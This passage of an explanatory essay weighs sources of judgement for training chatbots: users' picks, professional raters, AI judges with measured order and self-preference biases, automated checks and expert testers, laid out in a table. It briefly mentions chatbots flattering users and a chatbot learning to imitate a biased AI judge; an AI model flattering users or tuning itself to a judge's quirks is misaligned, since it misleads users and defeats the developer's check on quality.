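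### The bias of everyone else

The strongest reason to keep users' picks is that somebody else's judgement would have to replace them. That judgement often comes from professional raters, and Lambert asks who they are and how their workplace influences their choices. Ghafouri's results show that raters can be inconsistent too, and demographic and psychological traits did little to predict which raters were inconsistent.

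AI judges are cheaper, but they have biases of their own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, had them compare each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. They chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. A developer can detect and discard these verdicts, which isn't practical with users who see each pair once. Many judges also favoured answers from their own or related models, typically by 5 to 11 percentage points, and reversing the order doesn't help with this. A chatbot trained on such a judge's choices could learn to sound like the judge.

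AI judges also don't reproduce users' choices especially well. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with Arena votes and with a method that scores answers by the facts they contain. GPT-4.1 agreed with more of the voters' clear choices than the fact-based method did, but it also picked the opposite winner more often (1,102 times against 817), partly because it called a tie on only 4.25% of requests. The voters may have been wrong in some of those cases.

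No single group has to judge everything, however. The table suggests how a developer might divide the work.

| Source of judgement | Well placed to judge | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A user's pick | Tone, layout, fit with the user's situation | Confident errors, flattery, later consequences |
| A user's report after the outcome | Whether the advice worked | Errors that never come to light, harm from not acting |
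| An outside rater with time and sources | Facts, and whether the answer wrongly takes the user's side | The user's circumstances |
| An automated check | Maths, code, explicit instructions | Anything the check doesn't cover |
| An AI judge | Large numbers of routine comparisons | Its own preference for familiar writing |
| Expert testers before release | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to measure | Rare behaviour, and what ordinary users need |

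In the gardener's case, the developer would trust the user's pick on whether five headings were too many, but ask a plant specialist about the yellow leaves. The developer would still decide which questions are matters of taste and which are matters of fact, and people will disagree about where to put questions on politics, religion or how to treat a difficult relative. Developers could make this power easier to check by publishing how often they overrule users' choices, and on which subjects.
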